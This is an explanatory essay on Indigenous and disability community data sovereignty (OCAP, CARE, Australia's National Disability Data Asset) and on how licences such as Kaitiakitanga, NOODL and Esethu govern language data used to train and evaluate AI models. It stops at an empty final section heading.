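# Community Data Sovereignty for AI Training and Evaluation Data: CARE, OCAP and Disability-Led Governance

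## What do CARE and OCAP ask for, and how are AI datasets used?

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that an Indigenous people has authority over data about itself and its land, language and knowledge. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba et al., 2020) defines such data broadly to include census and health records, information about lands and resources, oral histories and clan knowledge, regardless of who gathered them. It adds that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most of this data, so the people it describes usually have to ask someone else for it.

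Data governance concerns who decides how data is collected, stored, shared and used, and by what procedure. Two sets of principles dominate the discussion. OCAP (ownership, control, access, possession) comes from First Nations in Canada, and CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) comes from an international network of Indigenous researchers and their allies. Both grew mainly out of disputes over research that used health surveys, blood samples and interviews. AI developers now want some of the same material to train and test their models. How far the principles apply to AI depends on what they require and on what developers do with a dataset.

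### OCAP

In 1994 the Canadian government decided to exclude First Nations people living on reserves from three major population surveys. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *About FNIGC* reports that in 1996 the Assembly of First Nations, the national body of First Nations chiefs, formed a committee to design its own health survey. Committee member Cathryn George came up with "OCA" at a brainstorming session in 1998. The name also referred to the Oka Crisis of 1990, a standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. The committee soon added the P to make OCAP.

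The First Nations Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP) or Self-Determination Applied to Research* (2005) sets out the many grievances behind OCAP, including the common complaint "We've been researched to death." Researchers arrived with finished, funded designs and asked only for approval. They used leftover blood for new studies without consent and often did not report their results back.

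The First Nations Information Governance Centre looks after OCAP today but did not invent it. Some writers mistakenly credit the Centre with inventing it, including in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on assistive technology. The chiefs gave the Centre its mandate in December 2009, and it became a non-profit corporation in April 2010, twelve years after the brainstorming session. It later trademarked the OCAP name because researchers were misrepresenting the principles. In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the Centre stresses that the principles belong to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general, and that each nation may interpret them in its own way.

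Under the ownership principle, a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. The Mi'kmaw Ethics Watch reviews research proposals in eastern Canada under guidelines that place ownership of Mi'kmaw knowledge and heritage with the Mi'kmaw communities.

Control means that First Nations may direct every stage of research and record-keeping that affects them, from the design of a study to the management of its files. In the First Nations health survey, nobody releases a community's statistics without permission from that community's authorities. Regional figures need regional permission, and a committee appointed by the chiefs decides whether to release national ones.

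Access means that First Nations must be able to get data about themselves, wherever those data are held, and that they decide who else can. *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Data Governance in Health Research*, a systematic review, describes how this works at ICES, a health-data institute in Ontario, where researchers who want records with Indigenous identifiers must apply to a committee that the relevant Indigenous organisation sets up and appoints.

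Possession is physical control of the data, which means a community does not have to rely on someone else's promise. The committee added the word after a legal review by Krista Yao, who pointed out that anyone could obtain government-held statistics through an Access to Information request, no matter who owned them or what the parties had signed.

Many researchers reject the idea that anyone can own data. *Self-Determination Applied to Research* replies that governments and universities have long owned data without questioning it, and that the people most opposed to data ownership tend to have a lot of data themselves. This is a fair point, but the fact that data ownership is common doesn't make it a good arrangement.

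### FAIR and CARE

Scientists, meanwhile, worried that research data lose their value when nobody can find, open or combine them after a project ends. In 2016 a group of them published the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (in formats that other systems can read) and reusable. FAIR data do not have to be open, though people often assume they do. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) explains that a FAIR dataset can require people to apply for access, as long as the conditions for access are clear.

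Indigenous researchers objected to what FAIR leaves out. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) criticizes the open-data movement for encouraging sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". Drafting began at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018, where participants compared Indigenous frameworks, including OCAP, with mainstream ones. They concluded that the mainstream principles already dealt well enough with the data themselves, so they focused CARE on people and purpose and intended it to work alongside FAIR.

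Each of the four CARE principles has three sub-principles, which are worded rather abstractly. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) makes them concrete by matching them to rules that Native nations in the United States had already written for researchers. Three of the four examples below come from that paper.

Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data. The Cherokee Nation supports only research that involves close collaboration with the nation and addresses Cherokee needs.

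Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples have rights in data about them, including the right to free, prior and informed consent, and may set the rules for how those data are used. AI cases have started to appear under this principle. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on software for spotting Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project bars unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it.

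Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data must show how its use helps the people concerned, and must help them gain the skills and equipment to manage data themselves. For example, the research committee of the Mohawk Nation at Akwesasne looks for education, training or authorship for project participants.

CARE's Ethics principle puts the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples first at every stage of the data life cycle, including future uses. Indigenous peoples themselves judge what counts as harm. The Gila River Indian Community in Arizona asks medical researchers what control the community will have over present and future use of the data, and how it will exercise that control.

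Other Indigenous peoples have also set out principles for their data. The Māori network Te Mana Raraunga published six principles and sixteen sub-principles in 2018, and the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective Maiam nayri Wingara issued a statement in Australia the same year. The Gaborone workshop drew on both. The Saami Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* followed in 2024. All of these build on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves and to control their cultural heritage, languages and knowledge. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2020 that CARE might also serve other groups that want a say over data about them, and some disability communities now claim such a say.

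### Holding the data, or answering for them

OCAP and CARE differ in kind, though they are often presented as two versions of one thing. OCAP is a claim by First Nations to hold the data, ultimately on their own machines. CARE is addressed largely to the institutions that hold the data now, and much of it sets out duties: governments must support Indigenous use, researchers must report on benefits, and curators must record where data came from and what limits apply. The difference is not absolute. CARE's "Authority to control" principle claims power as well as good treatment, and the 2005 OCAP paper treats possession as a means of protecting ownership, not as a condition of it.

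Still, the difference shows up in practice, where an institution can meet most of the CARE principles and keep control of the data. SAMINOR is a large health survey in parts of Norway where Sámi and other people live. *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* (Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson, 2026) describes how its data are shared. A university is the legal controller. Before the university releases any data, the project board checks that the applicants know something of Sámi culture and society and have obtained collective consent, and the applicants' institution then signs a time-limited contract. Melhus and Broderstad (2024) found that this system met most of the CARE principles. But they doubted that the study had achieved data sovereignty, because CARE does not deal with who owns research data and the SAMINOR data lie outside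 Sámi control. The Saami Council built SODA on CARE and added ownership.

CARE is also harder to check than FAIR. A researcher can assess alone whether a dataset is FAIR because the test is mostly technical, but checking CARE requires talking to people. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* that no process yet existed for judging whether a research project met the principles. Siri and colleagues now point researchers to a "CARE maturity model", which rates an institution's progress in applying the principles.

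### One recording, from microphone to product

These requirements assume that someone holds a file and others ask to use it. AI development starts that way but does not stay that way. Suppose an elder tells a ten-minute story in her own language to a visiting linguist.

The linguist records the story, and the sound file is stored on a university server with a note of the speaker's age, dialect and home village. There is probably a consent form, which probably mentions research and teaching. This is collection, which can also happen without any meeting. If the university puts its archive online, a company's crawler (a program that copies web pages and media in bulk) can take the story without anyone in the community knowing.

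The next step is labelling. A speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, usually learns from short clips paired with the words spoken in them. Somebody fluent has to cut the story into clips, say a hundred of six seconds each, and type out the words in each one. That person also decides on spelling, dialect, and what to do about a name that people should not write down. This produces a new text, which developers can use to train other kinds of AI as well. Developers can also use unlabelled recordings, because they train speech models on raw sound before they add the transcripts.

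The developers then divide their clips into training data, which the model learns from, and evaluation data, or a benchmark, which they keep apart to measure how well the model works. The story can go into either set. The developers should put all of one speaker's clips in the same set, since otherwise they test the model on a voice it has already learned and the score comes out too good.

If the elder's story goes into the training set, the program takes a clip, predicts the words, compares the prediction with the transcript and slightly adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. It repeats this many times across the whole set. Her story changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, mixed with the effects of every other recording, so the model contains no separate file of it. Deleting the sound file from the server afterwards does not change the weights.

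The OCAP writers warned in 2005 that once a community shares individual records, rather than only tables of totals, the possible uses of those records become hard to predict and track. They suggested, among other options, that communities keep the records and run analyses for outsiders. The warning applies to AI training sets because developers need every clip and transcript, not just totals.

If the story goes into the test set instead, the model never learns from it. The developers play the clips to the finished model, compare its output with the human transcript and report a score, usually the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. For example, if the speaker says (in English for convenience) "the river was high so we walked to my aunt's" and the model outputs "the liver was high we walked on to my aunt's",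 one word is wrong ("liver" for "river"), one is missing ("so") and one is added ("on"). Three errors over ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30 percent. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100 percent if the model adds enough words.

The measure is crude because losing the word "river" counts the same as losing "so", although only the first mistake spoils the story. It is also uneven across languages. In many Indigenous languages of North America, a single long word can express what takes a whole sentence in English, and one wrong ending makes the entire word an error.

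Scores on test clips help a company decide whether its product is good enough to sell to speakers of that language, so testing has influence even though it doesn't change the model's weights and may seem safer than training. If the developers publish a test set, another developer's crawler may add it to a training set.

After testing, the developer releases the model. It may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, copy and change the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. A medical software firm might fine-tune the speech model on doctors' dictation and sell the result to clinics. The firm never needs the elder's recording and very likely doesn't know it exists. "Downstream" refers to everything that happens after the data or a model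 leaves the people who collected the data. By this stage, several organisations separate the clinic from the only outsider who ever met the elder.

A First Nation that holds the sole copy of such a recording can refuse at the start, or set terms through a licence. Once a model trained on the recording has been released, holding the file gives the nation no control over the model's weights. It is also unclear whom CARE's duties bind then. They fall on "those working with Indigenous data", and a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's weights could argue, with some justification, that it has never worked with any. CARE does address later uses, and calls for metadata (the descriptive notes stored with a file) to record where data came from and any limits on their reuse. But training uses only the clip and the transcript, not the metadata that records the speaker's village and any limits she set.

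## Who speaks for a community, and do the principles fit disabled people?

OCAP and CARE both give rights to a community, but someone has to act on its behalf. If a company asks permission to use the elder's story for its speech recogniser, it has to find out who is entitled to agree or refuse, and whether that person's decision binds everybody else.

### Nations, cities and dissenters

Where an Indigenous people has a government, outsiders can ask that government for consent. Under the UN declaration, states should seek consent through a people's "own representative institutions". A tribal government usually has a roll of citizens and a way of choosing leaders, and often has a board that reviews research. In 2002 the Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research on its land. Citizens who disagreed could lobby the tribal council or vote against its members, as with any other law.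 The moratorium did not need everyone's agreement because the nation had an accepted way to make and change such rules.

Languages often cross the boundaries between governments. There are three federally recognised Cherokee tribes, two in Oklahoma and one, the Eastern Band, in North Carolina. If the Cherokee Nation let a company train on its recordings and the Eastern Band refused, the company could respect both decisions by leaving out the Eastern Band's recordings. But the model could still be used to transcribe Eastern speakers, probably with more mistakes because their dialect differs, so the refusal would protect the recordings without keeping the technology away from the language. The First Nations health survey can handle separate permissions by publishing one region's total and withholding another's, but a speech model is harder to divide.

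Most Native Americans live outside reservations, where a tribe's research rules generally don't apply. This led to a dispute over *All of Us*, a US National Institutes of Health project to collect DNA and health records from a million people, which opened to volunteers nationwide in 2018. Tribal leaders objected that it was enrolling Native people in cities without consulting the tribes. The institutes eventually agreed not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's agreement, but people in cities could still join on their own consent. A Navajo volunteer in Phoenix could therefore provide DNA that reveals a good deal about her cousins on the reservation. Speech companies can avoid a tribal board in the same way, by recruiting speakers in large cities.

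Some nations have more than one body that claims to speak for them. When a company planned the Coastal GasLink pipeline across Wet'suwet'en territory in British Columbia, most of the elected councils, which run the reserves under Canadian law, signed agreements with it. Hereditary chiefs, who claim authority over the wider territory, refused. Many companies in such cases go to whichever body is more likely to agree, and a developer looking for language recordings could do the same.

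A community member may also want to share what the group would withhold. Research with Indigenous communities usually needs consent from both the community and each participant, so the community can stop a project and individuals can decline to join one it has approved. The two can disagree, as when an elder wants her story on the internet and her nation's language committee does not. The committee may say that the story belongs to a clan or names people who should not be named, and that no one can take it back once a model has learned from it. The elder may reply that it is her voice and her life. Leaders can also have bad reasons for wanting silence, for instance if the story describes abuse by someone powerful.

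The strength of the committee's claim depends largely on whether she holds the story on the group's behalf. The claim is strong for a ceremonial story and weak for her memories of school. In practice, though, the committee will often decide which kind of story it is.

### Can disabled people make the same claim?

Disability communities have no territory, treaty or citizenship roll. Their case for a collective say over data about them starts from how other people have used it. In 1939 German officials sent asylums forms about their patients, and doctors used the answers to choose whom to kill. The first phase of that programme killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers.

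Recent misuse of data has been mostly bureaucratic, and disabled people remember it. The Sydney Policy Lab's *‘No Data About Us Without Us’* (2022) records the views of leaders of Australian disability organisations on a planned national dataset. Several brought up Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used automated data analysis to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. The government agreed a settlement with them in 2020. One participant said the government had refused a woman an assistance animal because her health reports mentioned past self-harm.

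Missing data do harm as well. *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of thirty nationally representative US federal surveys, none of which had a protocol for making data collection accessible to disabled people. The usual survey questions cover how well a person functions, so they miss many people with long COVID or psychiatric disabilities. A developer can't check whether a model treats disabled people worse if nothing in the test data shows who is disabled. I think individual consent doesn't help here, because a woman with long COVID can answer the survey or decline, but she can't by herself change the question that leaves her out. Only a group can press for that, so the harm from missing data is a better argument for a collective claim than the history of misuse, much of which strong privacy law could in principle prevent.

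The disability movement's slogan, "nothing about us without us", has some basis in law. Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) obliges governments to consult disabled people closely through their representative organisations. Article 31 requires governments to collect the statistics they need to carry out the convention, protect privacy while doing so, and make the results accessible to disabled people. The Indigenous declaration goes much further because its Article 31 includes a right to control heritage and knowledge, whereas the disability convention gives disabled people no power to refuse as a group.

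It would be hard to say who could exercise such a power. The United States has two rival national organisations of blind people. When the American Council of the Blind sued the Treasury to get banknotes that people could tell apart by touch, the National Federation of the Blind criticised the suit. A developer seeking the consent of "the blind community" could easily get a different answer from each. Many people who meet a legal definition of disability belong to no such organisation, and some don't consider themselves disabled.

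Medical privacy is another difficulty. Article 22 of the convention protects disabled people's health information "on an equal basis with others". If a committee could stop a woman with a rare disease from giving her own records to researchers, she would have less freedom than her non-disabled neighbour, and many disabled people are already tired of others deciding what is good for them.

Borrowing the Indigenous argument also carries a risk. Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the states that now surround them existed, and their claim to data follows from their claim to govern. Disabled people as a group make no such claim. If "data sovereignty" comes to mean any affected group's wish for a say, governments may find it easier to treat a First Nation as one more stakeholder to consult. OCAP's keepers guard against this by reserving it for First Nations. CARE lacks this safeguard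 because its creators are open to wider use.

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, the paper on assistive technology, credits Indigenous movements, OCAP and CARE, and states that it is not meant to displace those political claims. But it uses "sovereignty" to mean an individual disabled person's power to decide when to do something alone, when to do it with help, and on what terms. That may be a good way to think about a wheelchair or a screen reader, but it doesn't settle who should control a dataset.

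Writers on disability data justice mostly avoid these objections by proposing changes that don't need a disability government. In *Disability data futures*, Bonnielin Swenor wants disabled people involved in every phase of data work, and Gillian Mason wants them leading the institutions that build and regulate AI. Rupa Valdez wants disabled communities to help decide which problems AI should address. Denis Newman-Griffis takes up the differences among people and imagines a health record that patients and clinicians write together, in which AI helps to organise conflicting accounts without merging them. That approach suits a medical record better than a decision about whether to release a dataset, which has to be yes or no.

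Many Indigenous people are disabled, which complicates the comparison. Scott Avery, a First Nations scholar with disability quoted by the Sydney Policy Lab, gives the example of the Anangu people, whose language has words for being blind, being deaf or hobbling. These words describe how a person functions and are not derogatory. Aboriginal languages have no word for disability. One of the Lab's participants called disability "white man's word", and another said that among Aboriginal people, the family often makes decisions rather than the individual. A disability organisation that claimed authority over all disability data would therefore also be claiming First Nations people's data, under a category that many of them don't use.

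An organisation already exists to consult about those data. According to the First Peoples Disability Network's *National Disability Footprint Evaluation Community Summary* (2026), the network is the national body led by and for First Nations people with disability, and its work programme from 2022 to 2026 included data and research. A federal agency funded the programme, and the summary draws lessons about the time and funding that such work needs.

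A narrower claim than OCAP's withstands the objections. An organisation can control data that its members chose to give it, on terms they accepted, without being a nation. Some speech, sign-language and image datasets work roughly this way. No disability organisation can plausibly claim to own the records that governments already hold about everyone, but disabled people can claim a share in deciding how others use those records, and Australia has tried to give them that share.

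### Australia's National Disability Data Asset

The National Disability Data Asset links government records in areas such as health, education, employment and justice, with names removed, to show how disabled people fare. It is for policy research, not AI training, but its planners had to decide who could speak for disabled people and what they could forbid.

Ministers set up an advisory council for the pilot, which ran from 2020 to 2021. Bates and Katz (2025), in *The National Disability Data Asset (NDDA)*, interviewed people who took part. Officials drew up a list of names and a minister appointed the members, who worked unpaid. Many were academics. One interviewee, who was on about 17 government committees, said that some representative organisations joined after most of the decisions had been made, although they knew the policy questions from years of advocacy. Another thought members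 should be chosen for their skills rather than as representatives.

The project team also held about 140 meetings, interviews and other consultations. As part of this work, the Sydney Policy Lab interviewed 40 people from disabled people's organisations, advocacy groups and a few service providers between June and September 2021, and invited them to two workshops. The Lab acknowledged that it had not reached disabled people without jobs in such organisations and that its participants could not represent the whole community. Separate focus groups in October 2021 included people with intellectual disability, people with autism or psychosocial disability, young adults and people of Bhutanese background.

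All but one of the 40 liked the general idea, and most made their support conditional on disabled people helping to design and run it. They named three "red lines":

- Nobody should use the data in matters of a person's finances or to check compliance with rules.
- Nobody should use them to build personas, or "avatars". This came from a recent proposal for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds individual support. One participant described it as matching each person to one of 400 avatars and setting the funding accordingly.
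- Nobody should mine them for commercial gain.

The last of these was less firm than it sounds, because some participants, including one who worked for a service provider, hoped companies could use the data to make helpful products.

As safeguards, they asked for jobs for disabled people in the daily running of the asset, governance led by disabled people, an ethics body with strong disabled membership, and openness backed by continuing consultation. Some wanted disabled people to hold at least half the seats on the governing body, but participants did not agree on its exact make-up. A few warned that too many layers of approval could make the data impossible to use.

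Ministers accepted all the advisory council's recommendations except a 50:50 split on the permanent council. The permanent council has twelve members: six from governments, three outside experts and three from the disability community. Everyone except the officials is now paid. The community's reserved seats are a quarter of the total, though some of the experts may well be disabled themselves. One interviewee told Bates and Katz that the council sometimes seemed to have little power, because governments are the custodians of the datasets.

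The charter of the National Disability Data Asset (2025) meets some of the demands. Nobody may use the data to identify a person, to decide an individual's funding, or in automated tools for government enforcement, though trials and research on such tools remain possible with approval. The charter does not mention personas or commercial mining by name, but companies can't access the individual-level records because only governments and accredited universities may use them. The same rule excludes disability organisations. They may sponsor projects, and the charter sets a target of at least one project in five over any two years, but somebody else must handle the data. In OCAP's terms, they have some control, no possession, and access only to results.

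The charter goes further on changes to its list of permitted and forbidden uses. Anyone proposing a change must consult disabled people and the Australian Human Rights Commission, then win majority support from a committee of disabled people, their families, carers and representatives, before the proposal goes to the council. This is close to a collective veto, but it covers only changes to the rules. Individual projects go to an ethics panel of five people from outside government with ties to the disability community, who recommend only projects unlikely to cause harm.

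So far the rules have had little use. According to the National Disability Data Asset Council's *2024–2025 Annual Report* (2026), researchers could apply from December 2024 and had made seven requests by the end of June 2025. Five came from universities, two from the federal government and none from a disability organisation. None had been approved or refused. The main cause was difficulty with a 2022 federal law, the Data Availability and Transparency Act, rather than the layers of approval that participants had worried about. The asset was the first project to share data under the Act, which proved harder to use than governments had expected and delayed the linking of records. The council also put off asking disabled people what they wanted to learn from the data until more data were available.

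That July, two research groups, RAY and the CRE AHEAD (2025), argued for keeping the law in force but noted that no researcher yet had access. By the time the council published its report, governments were looking for a route that did not depend on the law. The National Disability Data Asset website now directs disability researchers to "existing assets", including a large collection of linked personal records that the statistics bureau already ran. The asset has also published its first completed project, on how people who receive government disability support use mental health services.

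The council's report describes an ethics panel that reviews every proposal to use the asset, but according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Disability Data Asset* page, the panel "may" review disability research projects. The difference could be loose drafting, or it could mean that the review the disability organisations asked for has become optional as the work moves to older datasets.

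## How are the principles written into licences and access rules?

Most developers who want a community's recordings will encounter the CARE or OCAP principles, if at all, only through a licence on a download page, a form they fill in or a contract they sign.

A licence is a permission. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) takes its definition from an English judge, who wrote in 1672 that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A licence therefore cannot restrict anything people may do without permission, as Creative Commons, the US non-profit behind the most popular ready-made licences, warns its users. Courts decide how much a community can stop people from doing without its permission.

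Creative Commons offers a few standard options. CC0 gives up all rights. CC BY requires credit. Adding NC rules out commercial use, and adding SA ("share-alike") means anyone who adapts the material must release the result on the same terms. The dataset's creator chooses the terms once, and they apply to everyone.

Okorie, a law professor in Pretoria, and Omino, who works at Strathmore University in Kenya, object to that uniformity. They describe four African researchers who build a dataset covering twenty languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, and a global company turns it into a translation tool that the contributors' own schools can't afford. The story is a composite of conversations the two had with African developers and linguists between 2019 and 2024, so it illustrates what people fear but isn't evidence of how often it happens. The fear is reasonable because, although anyone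 may use a CC0 dataset, few people have the computers and staff to make a product from it.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north founded more than thirty years ago, wrote the best-known alternative, the Kaitiakitanga licence. Its name comes from "kaitiaki", which means something like guardian or custodian. The licence is a family of short texts, one for each of Te Hiku's products. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the product that matters most for AI. An API is a connection through which one program uses another, and this one lets an outside app send speech to Te Hiku's models and get a result back without receiving the models.

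The preamble extends guardianship to the data, the models derived from the data, and the tools built from both, whereas most data licences cover only the data. Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit tikanga (Māori customs and protocols). It says it does not simply publish everything because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so by opening its data it would "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

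The first clause leaves guardianship of the API with Te Hiku. The second lists what nobody may use it for, and Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, gives the list:

- surveillance
- tracking
- building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech)
- mining Māori data
- anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

The first two bans protect people. Without them, an employer could use the API to transcribe and search its staff's phone calls in Māori. The next two protect the language data, because otherwise a company that can't get Te Hiku's recordings could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the API and train its own model on the transcripts. The last ban is open-ended, so Te Hiku can apply it to uses nobody has thought of yet, but a company can't be sure in advance what it covers.

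Two more clauses hold Te Hiku to the rule it imposes on others. Users remain the guardians of the data they submit, and they decide, according to the tikanga attached to the data, whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its service.

Te Hiku Media adapts its terms to each product. Its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a tool that runs users' uploads through an API, and treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a direct violation. Rongo, a pronunciation app, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, Te Hiku becomes guardian of the recordings and of the scores its model gave her. It may use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit its values and the revival of the language.

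Te Hiku decides who gets access, and the licence offers no appeal. The licence is also "living", meaning Te Hiku can change it. A company lawyer would dislike both terms, but they follow from the idea of guardianship, since a guardian couldn't do the job if every permission had to be settled in advance. A harder objection from within Māori society is that Te Hiku belongs to a few northern tribes, while all Māori share the language.

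In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), Karaitiana Taiuru argues that no single body represents Māori and that most tribes don't elect representatives. He rewrote Te Hiku's original licence as separate versions for Māori generally, tribes, sub-tribes, marae (the communal centres of Māori life), Māori organisations and families. In each version, the named group keeps guardianship of the data. Anyone may freely use and distribute the data with the licence attached, but not sell them or use them commercially.

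The preamble in Taiuru's versions still reserves access to the group, but the operative clause lets people use the data freely for non-profit purposes. A university could apparently train a model on the data without asking and publish the weights. Te Hiku's API terms don't allow that.

Te Hiku also has ways to enforce its version. Kukutai reports that anyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the banned purposes. Because users can reach the models only through the API, Te Hiku can cut off anyone who breaks the agreement, which it couldn't do if it had given them a copy of a dataset.

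### NOODL: different terms for richer countries

Te Hiku vets each user individually. Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wanted a licence that dataset creators could attach to a file without vetting each user, as with Creative Commons, but with terms that depend on who the user is. They launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in Dakar in September 2024.

Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains how the tiers work. Users in developing countries, meaning those the World Bank does not class as high-income, get terms much like those of a Creative Commons licence. They must give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Users elsewhere must do the same and also provide a benefit, named by the dataset's provider, before they use the data. Okorie and Omino suggest that this benefit could be money, access to computers, or a joint project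 in which the people who made the dataset help build the product.

Accounts of the first tier differ on commercial use. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on it in the legal text. But according to Okorie and Omino, who designed the licence, users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside Africa and the developing world. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a clause-by-clause summary by CIPIT, the Strathmore centre that helped draft the licence, describes the same restriction and adds that these users may share modified datasets only within developing countries. On that reading, a start-up in western Kenya could build a voice assistant in its own language and sell it in Germany but not in Kenya. The designers presumably want to spare communities from paying for products made from their own voices, but the rule would also keep the small local firms that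 NOODL is supposed to help from selling to their most likely customers.

It is also unclear who belongs in the first tier. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" Africa and developing nations. CIPIT's summary defines the data recipient as a citizen *and* resident of a developing country, though it allows that the term may cover others. A Kenyan doctoral student living in London would fit Okorie and Omino's wording but not CIPIT's definition, which requires residence as well as citizenship.

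CIPIT also sets out the rules that apply when something changes or goes wrong:

- Before sharing adapted material with someone outside the developing countries, a user must verify where the recipient is.
- A user who breaks the terms loses all rights, but gets them back by putting things right within 30 days.
- If the World Bank promotes a country to high-income, the licence ends for its users, who then have five years to comply before they become liable.
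- Providers agree not to assert their publicity and privacy rights where these would block a licensed use.

That last rule matters to anyone licensing speech, because a voice identifies the speaker. The provider can give up only its own rights, so it would need a separate agreement with each speaker.

Tarkowski supports the project but criticises the licence on two further points. As of April 2026, companies in China fell outside the stricter tier, although they include some of the world's largest AI developers. Even if the World Bank reclassified China, the five-year grace period would apply. The benefit-sharing terms were also undeveloped. The licence requires a user to transfer whatever benefit the provider indicates, but it gives no price, scale or example. The designers expect communities to decide what they want, but the licence doesn't oblige a provider to ask them.

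By then one dataset used the NOODL licence: DhoNam, a speech corpus in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence led the work. The people who collected the recordings took part in workshops on how to share them and chose NOODL themselves. That is a better process than most datasets get, but it took a lot of time and goodwill, which may be one reason only one dataset used the licence.

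### Esethu: Africa and everyone else

During the consultation on NOODL, people from Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, argued that the licence should distinguish between Africa and the rest of the world, since some developing countries are much more powerful than others. They later wrote their own licence. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents it with its first dataset, ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, a South African language.

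Anyone may use the dataset for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for "African entities". Rajab and colleagues admit that they struggled to define this term. They decided that a company qualifies if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. A foreign company that competes with diaspora-owned businesses might also meet the first condition by registering a subsidiary in Nairobi with its own head office.

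The two licences treat the same users quite differently.

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| German university, research only | Must provide a benefit first | Free |
| US company building a product | Must provide a benefit first | Pays a fee |
| Chinese company building a product | No benefit due (as of April 2026) | Pays a fee |
| Kenyan start-up building a product | No benefit due, but may sell only outside developing countries, according to Okorie and Omino | Needs an agreement, fee waived |

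Esethu is clearer about where the money goes. The makers' commercial agreement directs all proceeds to one of the makers, which must spend the money on producing more datasets in isiXhosa or, if both sides agree, other African languages. Speakers benefit by being paid to contribute to the next dataset. Rajab and colleagues describe this as community ownership, but the text gives no isiXhosa body a vote or a seat. Eight people recorded the first dataset, in a language with about eight million native speakers. The curators remain the dataset's stewards.

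The financial projection is also doubtful. Rajab and colleagues suggest that reinvested fees could take the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1 percent of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20 percent a quarter. Over twelve months that adds up to about 16 percent of that cost, which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price per hour. The larger figure must depend on something else, which the paper doesn't name.

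When the team fine-tuned a Meta speech model on the data, its word error rate fell from 35.6 to 31 percent, although the test set was forty minutes of clips from only two speakers.

### Labels and provenance records

Some tools set out a community's wishes without obliging users to follow them. The most developed are the Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, maintained by the organisation Local Contexts. A label is a digital tag that a community attaches to its material in somebody else's collection. It can record where the material came from, who should see it and how people should treat it. Kukutai gives the example of wax cylinders from 1890 that hold recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America. The Library of Congress owns the cylinders, and its catalogue now carries the tribe's labels, one of which marks the material as not for sale.

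Māori and US researchers later designed ten Biocultural Labels for research data, including genetic data. One records that a community has set conditions for consent. Others record that it is open to collaboration or to commercial use. Another covers material in which several communities have rights, a situation that no licence discussed here provides for. In New Zealand, three tribes have labelled a national biodiversity database, and a fourth has labelled DNA samples that a commercial laboratory collected from the environment.

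Kukutai acknowledges that the labels have no legal force. She sees them as a help to institutions that want to do the right thing, and as a foundation for stronger measures later. They are very useful to museum curators, who often have no other way to find out what a community wants. But nobody at an AI company sees the labels unless an engineer has programmed its crawler to look for them. Creative Commons similarly says that creators may make special requests, but that its licences don't require anyone to follow them.

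IEEE 2890, a recommended practice from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. It aims to set common terms and metadata fields so that a record of which people and place the data came from can stay with a file as it moves between databases, including those that supply AI systems. IEEE's recommended practices are advisory, using "should" where full standards use "shall", so this one binds a developer only if a funder, customer or law makes it a condition. Better records would still help, because no one can enforce a restriction on a recording whose origin is unknown.

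### Gates and contracts

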